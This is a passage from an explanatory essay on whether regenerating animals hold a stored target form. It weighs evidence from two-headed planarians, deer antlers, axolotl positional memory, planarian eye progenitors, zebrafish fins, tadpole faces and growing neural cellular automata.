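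In this model, cryptic worms arise because a memory has broken down, not because they hold a plan for a two-headed body. Their one-in-four odds come from the absence of the signal that normally determines the outcome. This fits poorly with the same paper's summary, which describes the altered body plan as stored in normal-looking worms. Pezzulo and colleagues (2019) suggest instead that a planarian may hold two latent memories, one of which takes effect after each injury. They compare this to a drawing that people see as either a duck or a rabbit but never as a mixture, and to memories that brain networks are thought to hold as attractors. Both proposals are compatible with a worm that has two attractors and no other record of its shape.

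All this work, including the earlier octanol study, comes from Levin's laboratory and its collaborators. Silencing three gap-junction genes also produces two-headed worms, which makes an unrelated side effect of octanol less likely. Outside this group, Marsh and Beams used electrical signals in the 1940s and 1950s to control which end of a regenerating planarian fragment became the head, as *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* describes. Their work supports a role for voltage during regrowth, but they did not test whether worms retain a changed voltage and act on it at the next injury. The 23 per cent result from cryptic worms most needs repeating in an unconnected laboratory, because so much of the case for a stored state depends on it.

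### Two-headed worms with single-headed descendants

In another flatworm, *Stenostomum brevipharyngium*, a second head need not be permanent. This microscopic species reproduces by growing a new head in the middle of its body and then dividing there. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* (Tratkiewicz and Gąsiorowski, 2025) describes an outbreak of two-headed worms in one laboratory dish. These worms had grown a backward-facing head where the front animal's tail should have been. About 30 other dishes had none, and the abnormal worms disappeared after roughly two months.

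While the outbreak lasted, the researchers cut six of these worms into three pieces each. The front piece was the front of the first animal, the middle piece was its rear half with the backward-facing head, and the rear piece was the second animal, which was about to separate. Most front and rear pieces recovered and began dividing normally, while three of the six middle pieces died. None of the survivors grew a second head, and neither did any of their descendants, including those from 10 divisions that began with middle pieces and 27 that began with rear pieces. An uncut two-headed worm kept both heads when it divided, but its offspring was normal.

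The experiments differ too much for this to count as a failed replication of the planarian result. Durant and colleagues removed both heads, whereas each *Stenostomum* piece kept one, and a remaining head may prevent another from forming at the opposite end. The extra heads probably had different causes too. Tratkiewicz and Gąsiorowski could not identify the cause in *Stenostomum*, but one of their suggestions is a mutation in some of the worm's stem cells, which would disappear once those cells had turned into head tissue.

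The fate of the middle pieces bears more directly on the two accounts. In a second experiment with five of them, three kept their backward-facing heads, grew tails at what had been the front, and reproduced normally. Their body axis had reversed, including the muscles and gut in the old trunk tissue. Either the trunk held no fixed record of which end was the front, or the head overrode it. This is what one would expect if a head organizes the tissue behind it, whichever way the head points.

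### Heads like those of other species

Octanol can also change the shape of a single head. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015), in *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, treated more than 243 tail-end fragments of *Girardia dorotocephala*, a planarian with a sharply pointed head. Some regrew the usual head, while others grew a triangular head like that of *Dugesia japonica*, a rounded one like that of *Schmidtea mediterranea*, or, least often, one with a thick neck and cat-like ears, as in *Polycelis felina*. Fragments in plain water always grew the normal head, as did fragments in hexanol, a similar alcohol that does not block gap junctions effectively.

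To measure the resemblance, the researchers marked matching points on each head and calculated how far apart the points lay after they had removed differences in size and rotation. Smaller numbers mean more similar shapes. They stress that the altered heads were closer to the species they resembled than to an uninjured *G. dorotocephala*. But the altered heads were only ten days old, so newly regrown *G. dorotocephala* heads of the same age are a fairer comparison. The figures from Emmons-Bell and colleagues give a mixed picture:

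| Species that the altered heads resembled | Altered worms measured | Distance from that species | Distance from uninjured *G. dorotocephala* | Distance from newly regrown *G. dorotocephala* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D. japonica* | 13 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| *S. mediterranea* | 6 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| *P. felina* | 5 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Only the five *P. felina*-like heads clearly match another species. The *D. japonica*-like heads were as close to normal regrown heads as to real *D. japonica*, and the rounded heads were closer to *D. japonica*, at 0.17, than to the species they are said to resemble. Inside the head, brain proportions and the distribution of dividing neoblasts also shifted toward those of *D. japonica* and *S. mediterranea*, which is some further evidence of resemblance, though each group had only four to eight altered worms.

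The new shapes did not last. By day 30, without further injury, the triangular heads had become indistinguishable from normal ones, and the rounded heads had become triangular, apparently on the way to the normal shape. Emmons-Bell and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the worm continually checks its shape against a target. If they are right, octanol disrupted the building of the head without rewriting the target. An attractor would also produce this return if the altered heads lay on a slope or in a shallow basin beside the normal one.

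The researchers suggest that each head shape is an attractor of the worm's electrical network, with the normal shape at the lowest point of the landscape. However, they found no simple match between a worm's voltage pattern and the shape of its head. They also simulated a head in which stationary cells release a chemical, and mobile cells move away from it and push against an elastic boundary. Switching off different stationary cells and softening part of the boundary produced rough versions of all four shapes. The simulated cells contained no description of any head, although the researchers chose which ones to switch off.

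### Antlers and claws

The clearest case of a new structure in a particular place comes from deer. They shed their antlers every year and grow new ones from pedicles, two permanent stumps of bone on the skull. Lobo and colleagues describe a white-tailed buck that injured its left antler early in one year's growth. An abnormal branch, which they call a "royal", grew there instead of the usual single point. For the next two years, with no new injury, the royal grew back in the same place. A smaller one also grew at the matching place on the right antler, which had never been injured.

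Their other example is a Siberian wapiti. A cut removed part of its antler bud when the antler was at about 40 per cent of its normal length. That year's antler had only a slight scar, but an extra tine grew at the site in each of the next two years. Since the deer had shed the injured antler before the extra tines grew, whatever preserved the location of the injury must have been elsewhere in the body.

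Researchers have reported the same phenomenon in fallow deer, red deer and moose. Injuries near the end of antler growth do not have this effect. Neither do injuries to a completely anaesthetized deer, which suggests that nerves or other electrical signals play a part. The antler researcher Bubenik says in The Western Producer's *Antler growth still baffles experts* that an antler will split where it was damaged the previous year, and on both sides, but that "we have no idea why."

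The published evidence is thin for such a striking claim. Lobo and colleagues illustrate it with one buck and one wapiti and give no sample sizes for the anaesthesia result. They also note that a deer's antlers gain branches until it matures, so a single buck, with no uninjured animals for comparison, is weak evidence that the injury caused the new branch on the other side. No one knows how precisely the new growth matches the old wound. But if the phenomenon is as specific as it appears in these two animals, it is harder to explain with a simple switch than anything planarians do.

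Handedness in fiddler crabs is closer to a simple switch. A young male has two small claws and loses one, with equal probability on either side. The remaining claw grows into a giant, and the lost one grows back small. From then on the crab is left- or right-handed. Even if it loses both claws, it regrows the giant one on the same side. Lobo and colleagues cite observations of this in nature and in the laboratory, without giving numbers.

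Something in the crab's body must preserve its handedness while both claws are missing, so the crab has a separable state. But that state need only distinguish left from right, and the layout of each claw could come from the ordinary dynamics of growth. The state also fails the test of rewritability for now, because no experimenter has found a way to change a crab's handedness once it is fixed.

### The inverse-problem argument

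Lobo and colleagues generalize from these animals by writing development as *G*(*m*) = *d*, where *G* is the fixed physical mechanisms of growth, *m* is the code they use, and *d* is the resulting anatomy. Working out *d* from *m* is a forward problem, which any embryo solves by growing. The inverse problem is to find which code would produce a desired anatomy.

They observe that an injury or a drug can change later anatomy in a specific and lasting way. Because the physical mechanisms are the same, they infer that the code has changed. If the code consisted of growth rules, the animal would have had to find new rules that produced exactly this change, and no general method exists for doing so. They compare the problem to changing the rules that each ant follows so that the anthill gains one extra chimney. Evolution can search for such rules by trial and error, but far too slowly to help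 an injured animal. In a code that corresponds to the body part by part, adding a branch requires only a local edit. They conclude that these animals must use a code of that kind.

The inference that the code has changed is flawed because *G*(*m*) = *d* leaves out the system's current state, which can matter as much as the code, as in the two-gene switch. A better formula would be *G*(*m*, *s*) = *d*, where *s* is the starting state. A brief treatment can then change *d* permanently by moving *s* into another basin, without changing *m*.

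The octanol pushed the worm into one of the states open to it, and the researchers then described that state as a new target. A push of this sort doesn't solve an inverse design problem, because neither the octanol nor the worm specified a second head. An inverse problem requires someone or something to have specified the result beforehand.

Inverse problems that are hard in general can be easy in particular cases. For example, it is easy to find the number whose cube is 8, even though cubing is a nonlinear function. Similarly, growth rules might include a few quantities, such as the threshold for starting a branch, that change one feature and leave most others alone. Editing Lobo and colleagues' branching rule had widespread effects, which is a reason for caution but does not prove that every gene network behaves the same way.

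These objections work well for two-headed worms and fiddler crabs, which can take only a few forms. They also work for the altered planarian heads, which may have few alternatives and are temporary. They work less well for antlers, because the new branch appears where the wound was. If a wound could occur anywhere and the new branch always grew at the same place, the attractor account would need a separate stable state for every possible position, or a continuous range of stable states. Something would still have to select the right state and preserve that selection until the next antler grew.

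How serious this is depends on how precise the effect is. In the white-tailed buck, the royal replaced an existing tine. If an antler has five tines and a lasting switch makes each one either simple or split, five switches are enough to specify 32 (2⁵) different antlers, and an injury to a tine only has to flip that tine's switch. The wapiti's extra tine is harder to explain this way, because no tine grew there before.

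Even the wapiti does not need a stored description of the whole antler. A lasting mark for "extra growth here" would be enough if it stayed tied to the same place in each new antler. Lobo and colleagues mention a suggestion that the memory lies in the deer's nervous system, and the nerves that grow into an antler could perhaps carry such a mark. The mark would be a stored instruction, which would count against the view that normal dynamics explain everything. But it would modify ordinary growth without specifying the result, and no comparator would have to check the antler against it.

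Altered antlers also tend to return to their original form over several years. Lobo and colleagues attribute this to the genes gradually restoring the original part-by-part code. They similarly suggest that fragments of two-headed worms that regrow normally may have lost the altered code and rebuilt the original from the genome. A fading mark or a slow drift back to the usual attractor would look the same. Since their account can accommodate both lasting change and recovery, neither outcome is a strong test of it.

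### A positional memory with a known mechanism

Researchers know much more about how salamanders store information for regrowing a limb. After an amputation, cells gather at the stump and form a blastema, the bud from which the new limb grows. *Limb blastema formation* reviews experiments in which researchers moved blastemas from the wrist, elbow or upper arm to a regenerating hindlimb. The transplanted cells ended up at the matching level, the ankle, knee or thigh. They evidently kept some record of their original position, which retinoic acid, a chemical related to vitamin A, could change.

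Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration*, identified part of the mechanism for another direction, from the thumb side of the limb to the little-finger side, in axolotls, a kind of salamander. Cells on the little-finger side keep making a small amount of the protein Hand2, as they have since the limb first developed. After an amputation, a fluorescent marker for Hand2 becomes about six times brighter, and some of these cells start to release Sonic hedgehog (Shh), the signal that also helps pattern the neural tube. Shh causes nearby cells to make more Hand2. When the limb is complete, Shh disappears, but Hand2 remains at a low level and prepares the cells for the next injury.

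The team rewrote this memory. They moved thumb-side cells to the little-finger side of another axolotl's limb, where the cells kept their original identity for two weeks. After the researchers amputated the limb, transplanted cells that joined the blastema switched on Hand2, while those left in the stump did not. After a second amputation, some of the converted cells made Shh, as native little-finger-side cells do. A drug that blocks Shh signalling prevented the conversion in all four limbs tested.

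A drug that activates the Shh pathway had the same effect without any transplant. A brief treatment during regrowth made thumb-side cells produce Hand2, and their descendants still produced it after the limb had regrown and the researchers had cut it again. This happened in all five treated limbs. Cells in uninjured limbs did not respond, so it seems the memory can change only during regeneration.

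Thumb-side cells were much easier to rewrite than little-finger-side cells. When Otsuki and colleagues moved little-finger-side cells to the thumb side, the cells kept making Hand2 through regrowth in all three limbs, although the team could not rule out that a few cells had lost both fluorescent markers and gone undetected. A feedback loop would explain the difference, because Shh from neighbouring cells can start the loop, which then sustains itself. The loop is probably not the whole mechanism, because Shh is absent from an uninjured limb and something else must maintain Hand2 between injuries.

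Hand2 comes closer than the planarian voltage pattern to meeting all three conditions for a stored state. It is separable from the limb's present shape, because cells with and without it can sit side by side in an intact limb. Researchers can also rewrite it and predict some of the consequences. Skin from the little-finger side usually causes an extra limb to grow when grafted into a suitable wound on the thumb side. When Otsuki and colleagues made thumb-side skin produce large amounts of Hand2, it caused an extra limb to grow in all eight grafts. Skin with only about half as much Hand2 did so in none of eight grafts, and little-finger-side skin with a damaged *Hand2* gene did so in none of six.

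This stored state relies on an attractor, at least during regrowth, because a brief signal pushes cells into a condition that feedback then maintains. The state specifies only a position, not the form of a whole limb. Cherubino and McCusker (2026), in *The cellular logic of limb regeneration*, describe regrowth as resulting from communication between cells with different positional memories, and the details of the limb have to emerge from that communication. In axolotls whose connective tissue cells all made large amounts of Hand2, the limbs grew only as spikes or did not grow at all.

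## Do regenerating tissues detect what is missing?

An axolotl cell can keep a record of its position whether or not the rest of the limb is there, but a comparator's output has to depend on how the present anatomy differs from the correct one. If a planarian had a comparator for its whole body, losing any organ should change what its stem cells do until the organ is back. Growth should stop because the anatomy is correct again. An extra or misplaced organ should also trigger some correction.

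### Removing one organ at a time

Neoblasts in the front half of a planarian's body constantly produce eye progenitors, cells committed to becoming part of an eye, which migrate to the eyes and replace cells that die. After a beheading, neoblasts produce many more eye progenitors. This increase may be a response to the missing eyes, or to the loss of the brain and other tissues removed with the head.

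In *Eye Absence Does Not Regulate Planarian Stem Cells during Eye Regeneration*, LoCascio, Reddien and Lapan (2017) found that losing an eye was neither necessary nor sufficient to make neoblasts, the planarian's stem cells, produce more eye progenitors. When they removed only an eye, production did not rise, yet the eye grew back. Production did rise after large head wounds that left the eyes intact. Large wounds also increased the production of progenitors for several other uninjured tissues.

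An eye can grow back without extra progenitors because the ordinary supply never stops. Suppose an eye gains two cells a day and each cell lives for 60 days, roughly the time a planarian takes to renew an eye. The eye will contain 120 cells. If the eye is removed, two cells a day still arrive at the same place, and none of them will be old enough to die for 60 days. The eye grows until it again has 120 cells and losses match gains, the same kind of balance that holds a substance at *a*/*k*. The numbers are illustrative, and a real eye reappears within about two weeks, but LoCascio and colleagues did find normal production and less cell death in the regrowing eye. LoCascio (2017), in *Mechanisms of tissue-specific regeneration in planarians*, calls this model of regeneration "target-blind".

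If the ordinary supply of eye progenitors determines how fast eyes regrow, worms with a smaller supply should regrow them more slowly. *Reduced adult stem cell fate specification led to eye reduction* compares a cave planarian, *Girardia multidiverticulata*, with its surface relative *G. dorotocephala*. Eighteen days after eye removal, the surface worms had fully formed eyes and the cave worms had poor ones or none. After 56 days, the cave worms' new eyes averaged six photoreceptor cells in four cases and 12 in the other eight. This is probably because cave worms make few eye progenitors, and they evidently did not compensate by producing more when an eye was missing.

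Bohr, Shiroor and Adler (2021) found a different answer for the pharynx in *Planarian stem cells sense the identity of the missing pharynx*. They put planarians in sodium azide for a few minutes, which makes the worms push the pharynx out of the body, and then plucked it off with forceps without cutting anything else. They counted pharynx progenitors, identified by the active gene *FoxA*, in a fixed area just in front of the pharynx. Three days after its removal, there were significantly more of these cells than in intact worms, but beheading had not changed the number after three days.

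Removing between 50 and 80 per cent of the pharynx raised the count, but slicing along it without removing tissue did not. Cutting tissue out of the worm's flank, right beside the pharynx, had no effect either. The types of progenitor that increased also depended on which tissues were lost. Beheading increased the progenitors for eyes, muscle, nerves and the excretory system, but removing the pharynx increased none of these. The intestine was the only exception, as its progenitors did not respond to either injury.

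### How both results can hold

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Bohr and colleagues gave worms a four-hour dose of a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which let them find the descendants of those cells a week later. Beheading and pharynx removal both increased the number of new cells in the pharynx when the dose came straight after the injury, but only pharynx removal did when the dose came a day later. An injury therefore seems to trigger a burst of cells that can join any nearby tissue, followed by more selective production. LoCascio and colleagues may have seen the unselective burst in their large wounds. Beheading added new cells to the pharynx without increasing the number of known pharynx progenitors, and nobody has identified where those new cells came from.

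The organs also differ in how they grow back. Scraping out an eye makes too small a wound to cause the sustained rise in cell division that follows larger losses, and Bohr and colleagues showed that this affects the eye's regrowth. They soaked worms for two days in nocodazole, a drug that stops cells from dividing. Worms that had lost only an eye still replaced it within a week, but beheaded worms grew no eyes in that time. The results were the same over five days with a drug that blocks ERK, a protein that relays signals inside cells.

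The two studies are therefore compatible. Neoblasts can respond to the loss of a pharynx and not to the loss of an eye. This is hard to explain with a comparator that holds a target for the whole body, because a missing eye departs from normal anatomy as much as a missing pharynx does.

It is also possible to explain the pharynx result without a comparator. Bohr and colleagues mention that an organ might give off a signal that holds back its own replacement, so that removing the organ lifts the restraint. Let *x* be the amount of pharynx tissue, and suppose that it changes as follows:

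*dx/dt* = 6/(1 + *x*) − *x*

The fraction is production, which falls as the pharynx grows, and the last term is ordinary loss. The pharynx settles at *x* = 2, where production and loss both equal 2. Removing the whole pharynx raises production to 6, and removing three-quarters of it raises production to 4. Slicing the pharynx or cutting off the head doesn't change *x*, so production stays at 2. This matches how pharynx progenitors responded to the different injuries, although nothing in the equation stores the number 2 or measures the distance from it.

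A separate signal of this kind for each organ could maintain roughly the right amount of each one. But this would fall well short of comparing the body with a target morphology, because the signal depends only on how much pharynx there is. The same amount of pharynx in the wrong place or shape would hold back production just as much, and the signals would be unchanged if all the worm's organs swapped places.

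The timing of the pharynx response is also evidence against both a comparator and the simple form of the inhibitor model. Planarians normally eat again about a week after losing a pharynx. Bohr and colleagues gave some worms nocodazole for one day, starting one day after the removal. Half of them could eat by day 20, and the last recovered on day 32. A one-day dose given immediately after the removal, or starting two days after it, caused no such delay. If a comparator or a lost inhibitor produced the signal, it should have continued until the pharynx was replaced, and the worms should have resumed regeneration as soon as the drug wore off. Bohr and colleagues infer that stem cells detect the loss through a brief signal tied to the injury. Worms that miss this signal may have to rely on the slower, everyday production of new cells, much as they do for an eye.

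### How growth ends

A comparator would also explain why growth stops at the right size. Zebrafish regrow a tail fin to its original length wherever it is cut, and they grow tissue faster when the cut is closer to the body, so they appear to detect how much is missing. In *Skeletal geometry and niche transitions restore organ size and shape during zebrafish fin regeneration* (2019), Scott Stewart and colleagues proposed how this could happen without any measurement of the new fin.

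The bony rays that support the fin taper toward their tips. After a cut, cells from inside each ray gather at the end of the stump and form a pool that releases a growth signal, Wnt5a. As these cells gradually turn back into ordinary ray tissue, the pool shrinks and growth slows, then stops when the pool is gone. A cut near the body goes through a thicker part of the ray, which supplies a larger pool, so more of the fin grows back.

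A simplified version shows how a fin can regrow to its original length. If a ray narrows evenly to a point, its width at any cut is proportional to the length beyond the cut. Suppose a cut removing 6 millimetres leaves a stump wide enough to form a pool of 600 cells, and a cut removing 2 millimetres leaves one wide enough for 200. Each cell in the pool adds a thousandth of a millimetre of growth per day, and a tenth of the remaining cells drop out each day. The larger pool then produces 600 × 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 6 millimetres in all and the smaller one produces 2, so both fins return to their original length.

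In this model, the information about the missing length is in the thickness of the stump, which is part of the present anatomy. The new fin's length has no influence on when growth stops, so the fin reaches the right length only if the pool shrinks at its usual rate. If only a twentieth of the pool dropped out each day, the fin would grow 12 millimetres to replace the missing 6.

Fish with the *longfin* mutation grow fins that are much too long. Stewart and colleagues later traced the mutation to a potassium channel, Kcnh2a, that is active in fin cells where it is normally absent, and concluded that this activity prolongs growth. Potassium channels affect membrane voltage, so a supporter of the stored-target account could say that the mutation lengthens a target held in the voltage pattern. The fin pool account at least explains step by step why growth would continue for longer. To match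 that, the stored-target account would have to identify how cells derive a length from the voltage and compare it with the fin they have built.

### Extra eyes that stay

Planarians with too many eyes offer a more direct test, because a comparator should detect an error in an uninjured worm. Hill and Petersen (2018), in *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance*, silenced *notum*, whose protein normally restrains Wnt signalling at the front of the body. Over 40 days, 129 of 143 uninjured worms grew a second pair of eyes in front of the original pair. Both pairs connected to the brain, and worms left with either pair alone still moved away from light.

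When the researchers cut out eyes from both pairs, all 40 new front eyes they removed grew back, but 37 of the 38 old eyes did not. Silencing *notum* had evidently moved the site where eyes form. The front eyes lay at the normal position relative to the brain, and the old ones were now too far back.

Hill and Petersen then followed four-eyed worms for 200 days, more than three times as long as a planarian takes to renew an eye, and both pairs were still there at the end. These results are hard to reconcile with any target. If the target has two eyes at the front site, the old pair is an error that the worms did not correct in 200 days. If silencing *notum* changed the target to one with four eyes, the worms should replace a lost old eye, but almost none did.

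A comparator could detect missing parts and ignore surplus ones, since a system that only builds can still use a target. But the experiments by LoCascio and colleagues showed that a missing eye does not raise the production of eye progenitors either, so such a comparator would have little role in regenerating eyes.

The old eyes needed new cells to last. When Hill and Petersen silenced *ovo*, a gene that eye progenitors need, both pairs of eyes disappeared within 60 days. In another test, new cells turned up in the old eyes of all 12 worms examined and in the front eyes of 11. The four-eyed worms made no more eye cells in total than two-eyed worms, so each eye was smaller. After the researchers removed an old eye, the front eye on that side grew larger than the front eye on the other side. An eye therefore seems to take in whatever progenitors come near it, even where a new eye could no longer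 form.

### A map, a trap and a wide supply

*Self-organization and progenitor targeting generate stable patterns in planarian regeneration* (Deniz Atabay, LoCascio and colleagues, 2018) describes worms given extra eyes by surgery alone. Its model has three parts. Positional signals form a map that marks a target zone for eyes and rescales when the body changes size. An existing eye traps passing progenitors, which is the self-organizing part. Progenitors arise over a broad region, so some can reach an eye that is in the wrong place.

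After a worm is beheaded, the map in the severed head stops matching the anatomy. As the head becomes a small whole worm, its target zone for eyes moves forward over two or three days, leaving the old eyes behind. MIT News' *A blueprint for regeneration* reports that if an experimenter then removes one eye, the position of the replacement depends on the timing. If the experimenter removes the eye three days after the beheading, the map has already shifted and no eye remains on that side to trap progenitors, so the replacement forms farther forward than the other eye. If the experimenter removes it on the day of the beheading, a small new eye starts to form at the old site before the map moves. That eye traps progenitors that arrive later, and the worm ends up with a symmetrical pair.

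Hill and Petersen found the same forward shift when they removed an eye two or four days after beheading. When they only damaged the eye on day four, it regrew in place, so a remnant was apparently enough to act as a trap.

To make a third eye, Deniz Atabay and colleagues cut off a planarian's head and also removed tissue from its side. As a result, some progenitors travelled too far from the existing eyes to be trapped there, and they started a new eye. The same operation on a three-eyed worm produced five eyes. All the eyes connected to the brain and responded to light. Atabay reports in *Mechanisms of self-organization in planarian regeneration* that worms kept their extra eyes for life.

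These worms are better evidence than two-headed planarians that a body can have several stable anatomies without a separate record of each. Octanol might have rewritten something stored in the two-headed worms, but here the researchers used no drug and silenced no gene. They used a model of where cells travel to predict which cuts would give an extra eye. The trapping of progenitors is enough to explain why the eyes last, although it doesn't rule out that each operation also wrote a new number of eyes into a target.

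The map marks a place for an eye before any eye is there, can disagree with the present anatomy, and moves when *notum* is silenced. By the tests of separability, readability and rewritability, it is a fair candidate for a stored state that specifies where eyes form, although it gives no instructions for building one. These experiments provide no evidence of a comparator. Progenitors move to the position the map marks unless an existing eye traps them on the way, and a mismatch between an old eye and the map does not itself seem to trigger anything.

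Misplaced eyes can still return to their normal position relative to the brain, as they did over several weeks in severed heads that Hill and Petersen left to regenerate. Hill and Petersen attribute this to turnover, in which the old eyes take in new cells as the body around them reorganizes. The process usually avoids producing a second pair of eyes, but three of 20 heads cut very close to the front grew extra ones without any change to their genes.

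Recent work has begun to identify how the trap works. In *Single-cell transcriptomics and RNAi screening define a hierarchical program*, Scimone, Canales and colleagues (2026) silenced 435 genes, beheaded the worms, and removed one eye from each severed head on the same day. The test is demanding because the small new eye has to keep trapping progenitors while the target zone moves forward. None of the 52 control heads formed a second eye farther forward, but heads did when the researchers silenced any of several genes, including four for cadherins and related proteins, which help cells stick together. A failure to form one normal eye on each side can therefore come from weaker attachment between cells, with no change to the map.

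Scimone and colleagues also transplanted eyes into the region behind the head where many progenitors arise. Eyes that lacked photoreceptors or pigment cells took in progenitors from the host and usually became complete. Even a single progenitor in the normal target zone could mature by itself, so an eye can begin to form without an existing eye to copy.

Lo and Petersen (2025), in *map3k1 suppresses terminal differentiation of migratory eye progenitors in planarian regeneration*, produced extra eyes in another way, by silencing *map3k1*, a gene that normally keeps eye progenitors from maturing until they reach their destination. The progenitors instead turned into eye cells along the route, and all 15 uninjured worms grew extra eyes. More appeared over three to eight weeks of treatment, although the brain was a normal size and almost every marker of the head-to-tail pattern was unchanged.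 After removal, eyes at the original site always grew back, while eyes at the extra sites grew back in half of cases.

These worms had a normal map and more eye cells than usual, yet they kept adding eyes. They showed no sign of a correction, but this evidence is a little weaker than that from the *notum* worms, because the silencing continued throughout and could have overwhelmed a slow correction.

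### Faces that partly correct themselves

Tadpoles provide the best evidence that an animal can correct abnormal anatomy. Vandenberg and colleagues reported in 2012 that disabling a pump that moves hydrogen ions caused a wide range of facial defects in embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and that some of the abnormal features became normal before metamorphosis. Pezzulo and Levin rely on results like this to argue that cells move the face toward a remembered shape.

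In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues measured how complete the correction was. They exposed embryos for a limited time to ethanol or to one of two drugs, thioridazine and ICI 118,551, and injected others with a molecule that hinders cartilage formation. They then measured eye shape and the angles of the nostrils and mouth, and scored the cartilage that shapes a tadpole's head.

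Tadpoles treated with thioridazine recovered best. More than 60 per cent had severely malformed cartilage early on, but only 13 per cent did at a later stage before metamorphosis. Their nostrils began more than 10 degrees out of line and finished within 3 degrees of normal. The corners of the mouth became indistinguishable from those of untreated tadpoles. Eye shape improved by about two-thirds but remained slightly abnormal on average. In one tadpole with two misshapen eyes, only one eye improved much.

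The other groups did less well. In the ethanol group, severe cartilage defects fell from 24 to 12 per cent. In the injected group, the share of tadpoles with malformed cartilage fell from about 80 to 43 per cent, but the affected eye stayed small, and the mouth angle improved on the uninjected side and worsened on the injected side. At least 90 per cent of the tadpoles treated with ICI 118,551 had severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage.

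So tadpoles can approach a normal face from several kinds of deformity. This is equifinality, and it fits both accounts. Pinet and colleagues also cite a finding that the facial cartilage of untreated tadpoles becomes more alike over the same period. Ordinary growth may therefore reduce differences between faces, as it would in a wide basin of attraction, and could explain part of the recovery after the drug was gone.

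The pattern of failures does not settle whether tadpoles detect missing tissue. A tadpole missing cartilage in part of its face is farther from normal than one with bent cartilage, so a comparator should give it the larger error signal. But Pinet and colleagues conclude that tadpoles at this age cannot make missing cartilage from scratch, so they could detect the defect and still fail to repair it, just as a thermostat can work while the heater is broken. The failure of tadpoles treated with ICI 118,551 to recover is therefore evidence about their means of repair, but very little evidence about whether they detected the defect.

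Gene activity gives some idea of how the tadpoles recover. The recovering tadpoles had more active *mmp1* and *mmp13*, genes for enzymes that break down the material around cells and so allow tissue to change shape. Thyroid hormone, which drives a tadpole's change into a frog, did not seem to be responsible, and Pinet and colleagues suspect another hormone, prolactin. The increased activity of these two genes is the nearest thing in this work to an error signal, since the abnormal face seems to come with an abnormal level of remodelling. However, cells could increase this activity in response to local strain or badly formed tissue, without any information about what a whole face should look like.

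Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared thioridazine with ivermectin, which can also give planarians two heads. Tadpoles treated with thioridazine again recovered a normal eye shape and mouth angle, although two cartilages of the lower jaw were still measurably too narrow. In tadpoles treated with ivermectin, the jaw defects persisted or worsened, and one jaw cartilage became more abnormal in every individual. Eyes that were normally shaped at the early stage were misshapen later.

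The two remodelling genes and a prolactin gene became somewhat more active only in the thioridazine tadpoles. If a comparator had produced this increase, the increase should have been at least as large in the ivermectin tadpoles, because their faces were at least as abnormal. Either these tadpoles did not detect the defect, or something prevented them from responding. Jones and colleagues found different patterns of nerves in the two groups and suggest that the nervous system takes part in remodelling, but they say it is still unclear how a tadpole detects a defect.

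Because ivermectin can alter membrane voltage, a supporter of the stored-target account could argue that it changed the target, so that the face grew steadily toward a wrong form. That would explain why normal-looking eyes became abnormal. Lasting damage to the muscles and nerves around the jaw would also explain this, and the ivermectin tadpoles had muscle defects that did not improve. Altered voltage alone is not enough to make a defect permanent, because the embryos in the 2012 experiments also had altered voltages and some of their faces recovered.

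## Simulated tissues in which the location of the target is known

The designer of a simulated tissue can look for a record of the target form, because the designer chose everything the cells have to work with. Nobody can search a tadpole in the same way for a record of a normal frog face. A simulation can therefore show that a mechanism is sufficient for regrowth, but not that any animal uses it.

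Much of this work uses neural cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of simulated cells that repeatedly update their states by the same local rule. In a neural cellular automaton, that rule is a small, trained neural network. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues used them to grow small pictures, including a lizard, from a single cell.

### A lizard from one cell

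Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour and a fourth gives its opacity. A cell is alive if it or a neighbour has an opacity above 0.1. Training determines what the other 12 numbers do, and Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest thinking of them as chemical concentrations or voltages.

At each step, a cell receives its own 16 numbers and, for each number, two estimates of how steeply it changes across the surrounding three-by-three block, one from left to right and one from top to bottom. The network passes these 48 inputs through 128 intermediate units and returns 16 amounts to add to the cell's state. Every cell uses the same network, which has (48 × 128 + 128) + (128 × 16 + 16) = 8,336 adjustable numbers, or weights. Each cell skips half of its updates at random, so the cells do not all update together. The simulation resets dead cells to zero.

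During training, a computer runs the grid for 64 to 96 steps and compares the visible result with a 40-by-40-pixel target picture. The loss is the average squared difference between the two. The computer works back through the steps to find how each weight affected the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and starts again.

The loss is a comparator, because it depends on the difference between the present pattern and a stored picture. But it changes only the weights, and only during training. When the trained automaton grows a lizard, the picture is absent and no cell receives any measure of error.

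### Three ways to train it

Automata trained in this way produced the right pictures and then went on changing. Some patterns died out, some kept growing, and a few were almost stable. The training had required only that growth reach the picture somewhere between steps 64 and 96, so the picture was not reliably an attractor.

In a second version, Mordvintsev and colleagues kept a pool of 1,024 states, all of them single seeds at first. In each training round, they drew a batch from the pool, ran the automaton on it, adjusted the weights based on the result and put the new states back. Later rounds often began with finished or malformed lizards, so the weights had to keep the good ones stable and improve the bad ones. A fresh seed replaced the worst state in each batch so that the automaton would still be able to grow the picture from one cell. This training made the picture an attractor.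 Some patterns also recovered from damage, although training had not included any. The lizard recovered quite well, while others regrew only in part.

For the third version, the researchers also erased random circles from three of the best-formed patterns in each batch to widen the basin of attraction. These automata regenerated much more reliably, even after rectangular cuts, which the training had not included.

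All three versions had the same kind of cell and network and the same type of target picture, but their training covered different starting states. That difference was enough to turn a pattern that fell apart into one that regrew. So a tissue can rebuild a detailed form without a target being present during regrowth. Mordvintsev and colleagues nevertheless write that real anatomy depends on "a physiological circuit that stores a setpoint", and cite two-headed planarians. They may be right about planarians, but their automaton shows that regeneration alone is not evidence of a stored setpoint.

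Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) later checked whether the lizard is an attractor. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, they trained three copies in which every cell updated at every step. The picture looked still, but the states of all three kept changing by tiny amounts, one in a regular cycle and the other two in a more complicated pattern that probably never repeats exactly.

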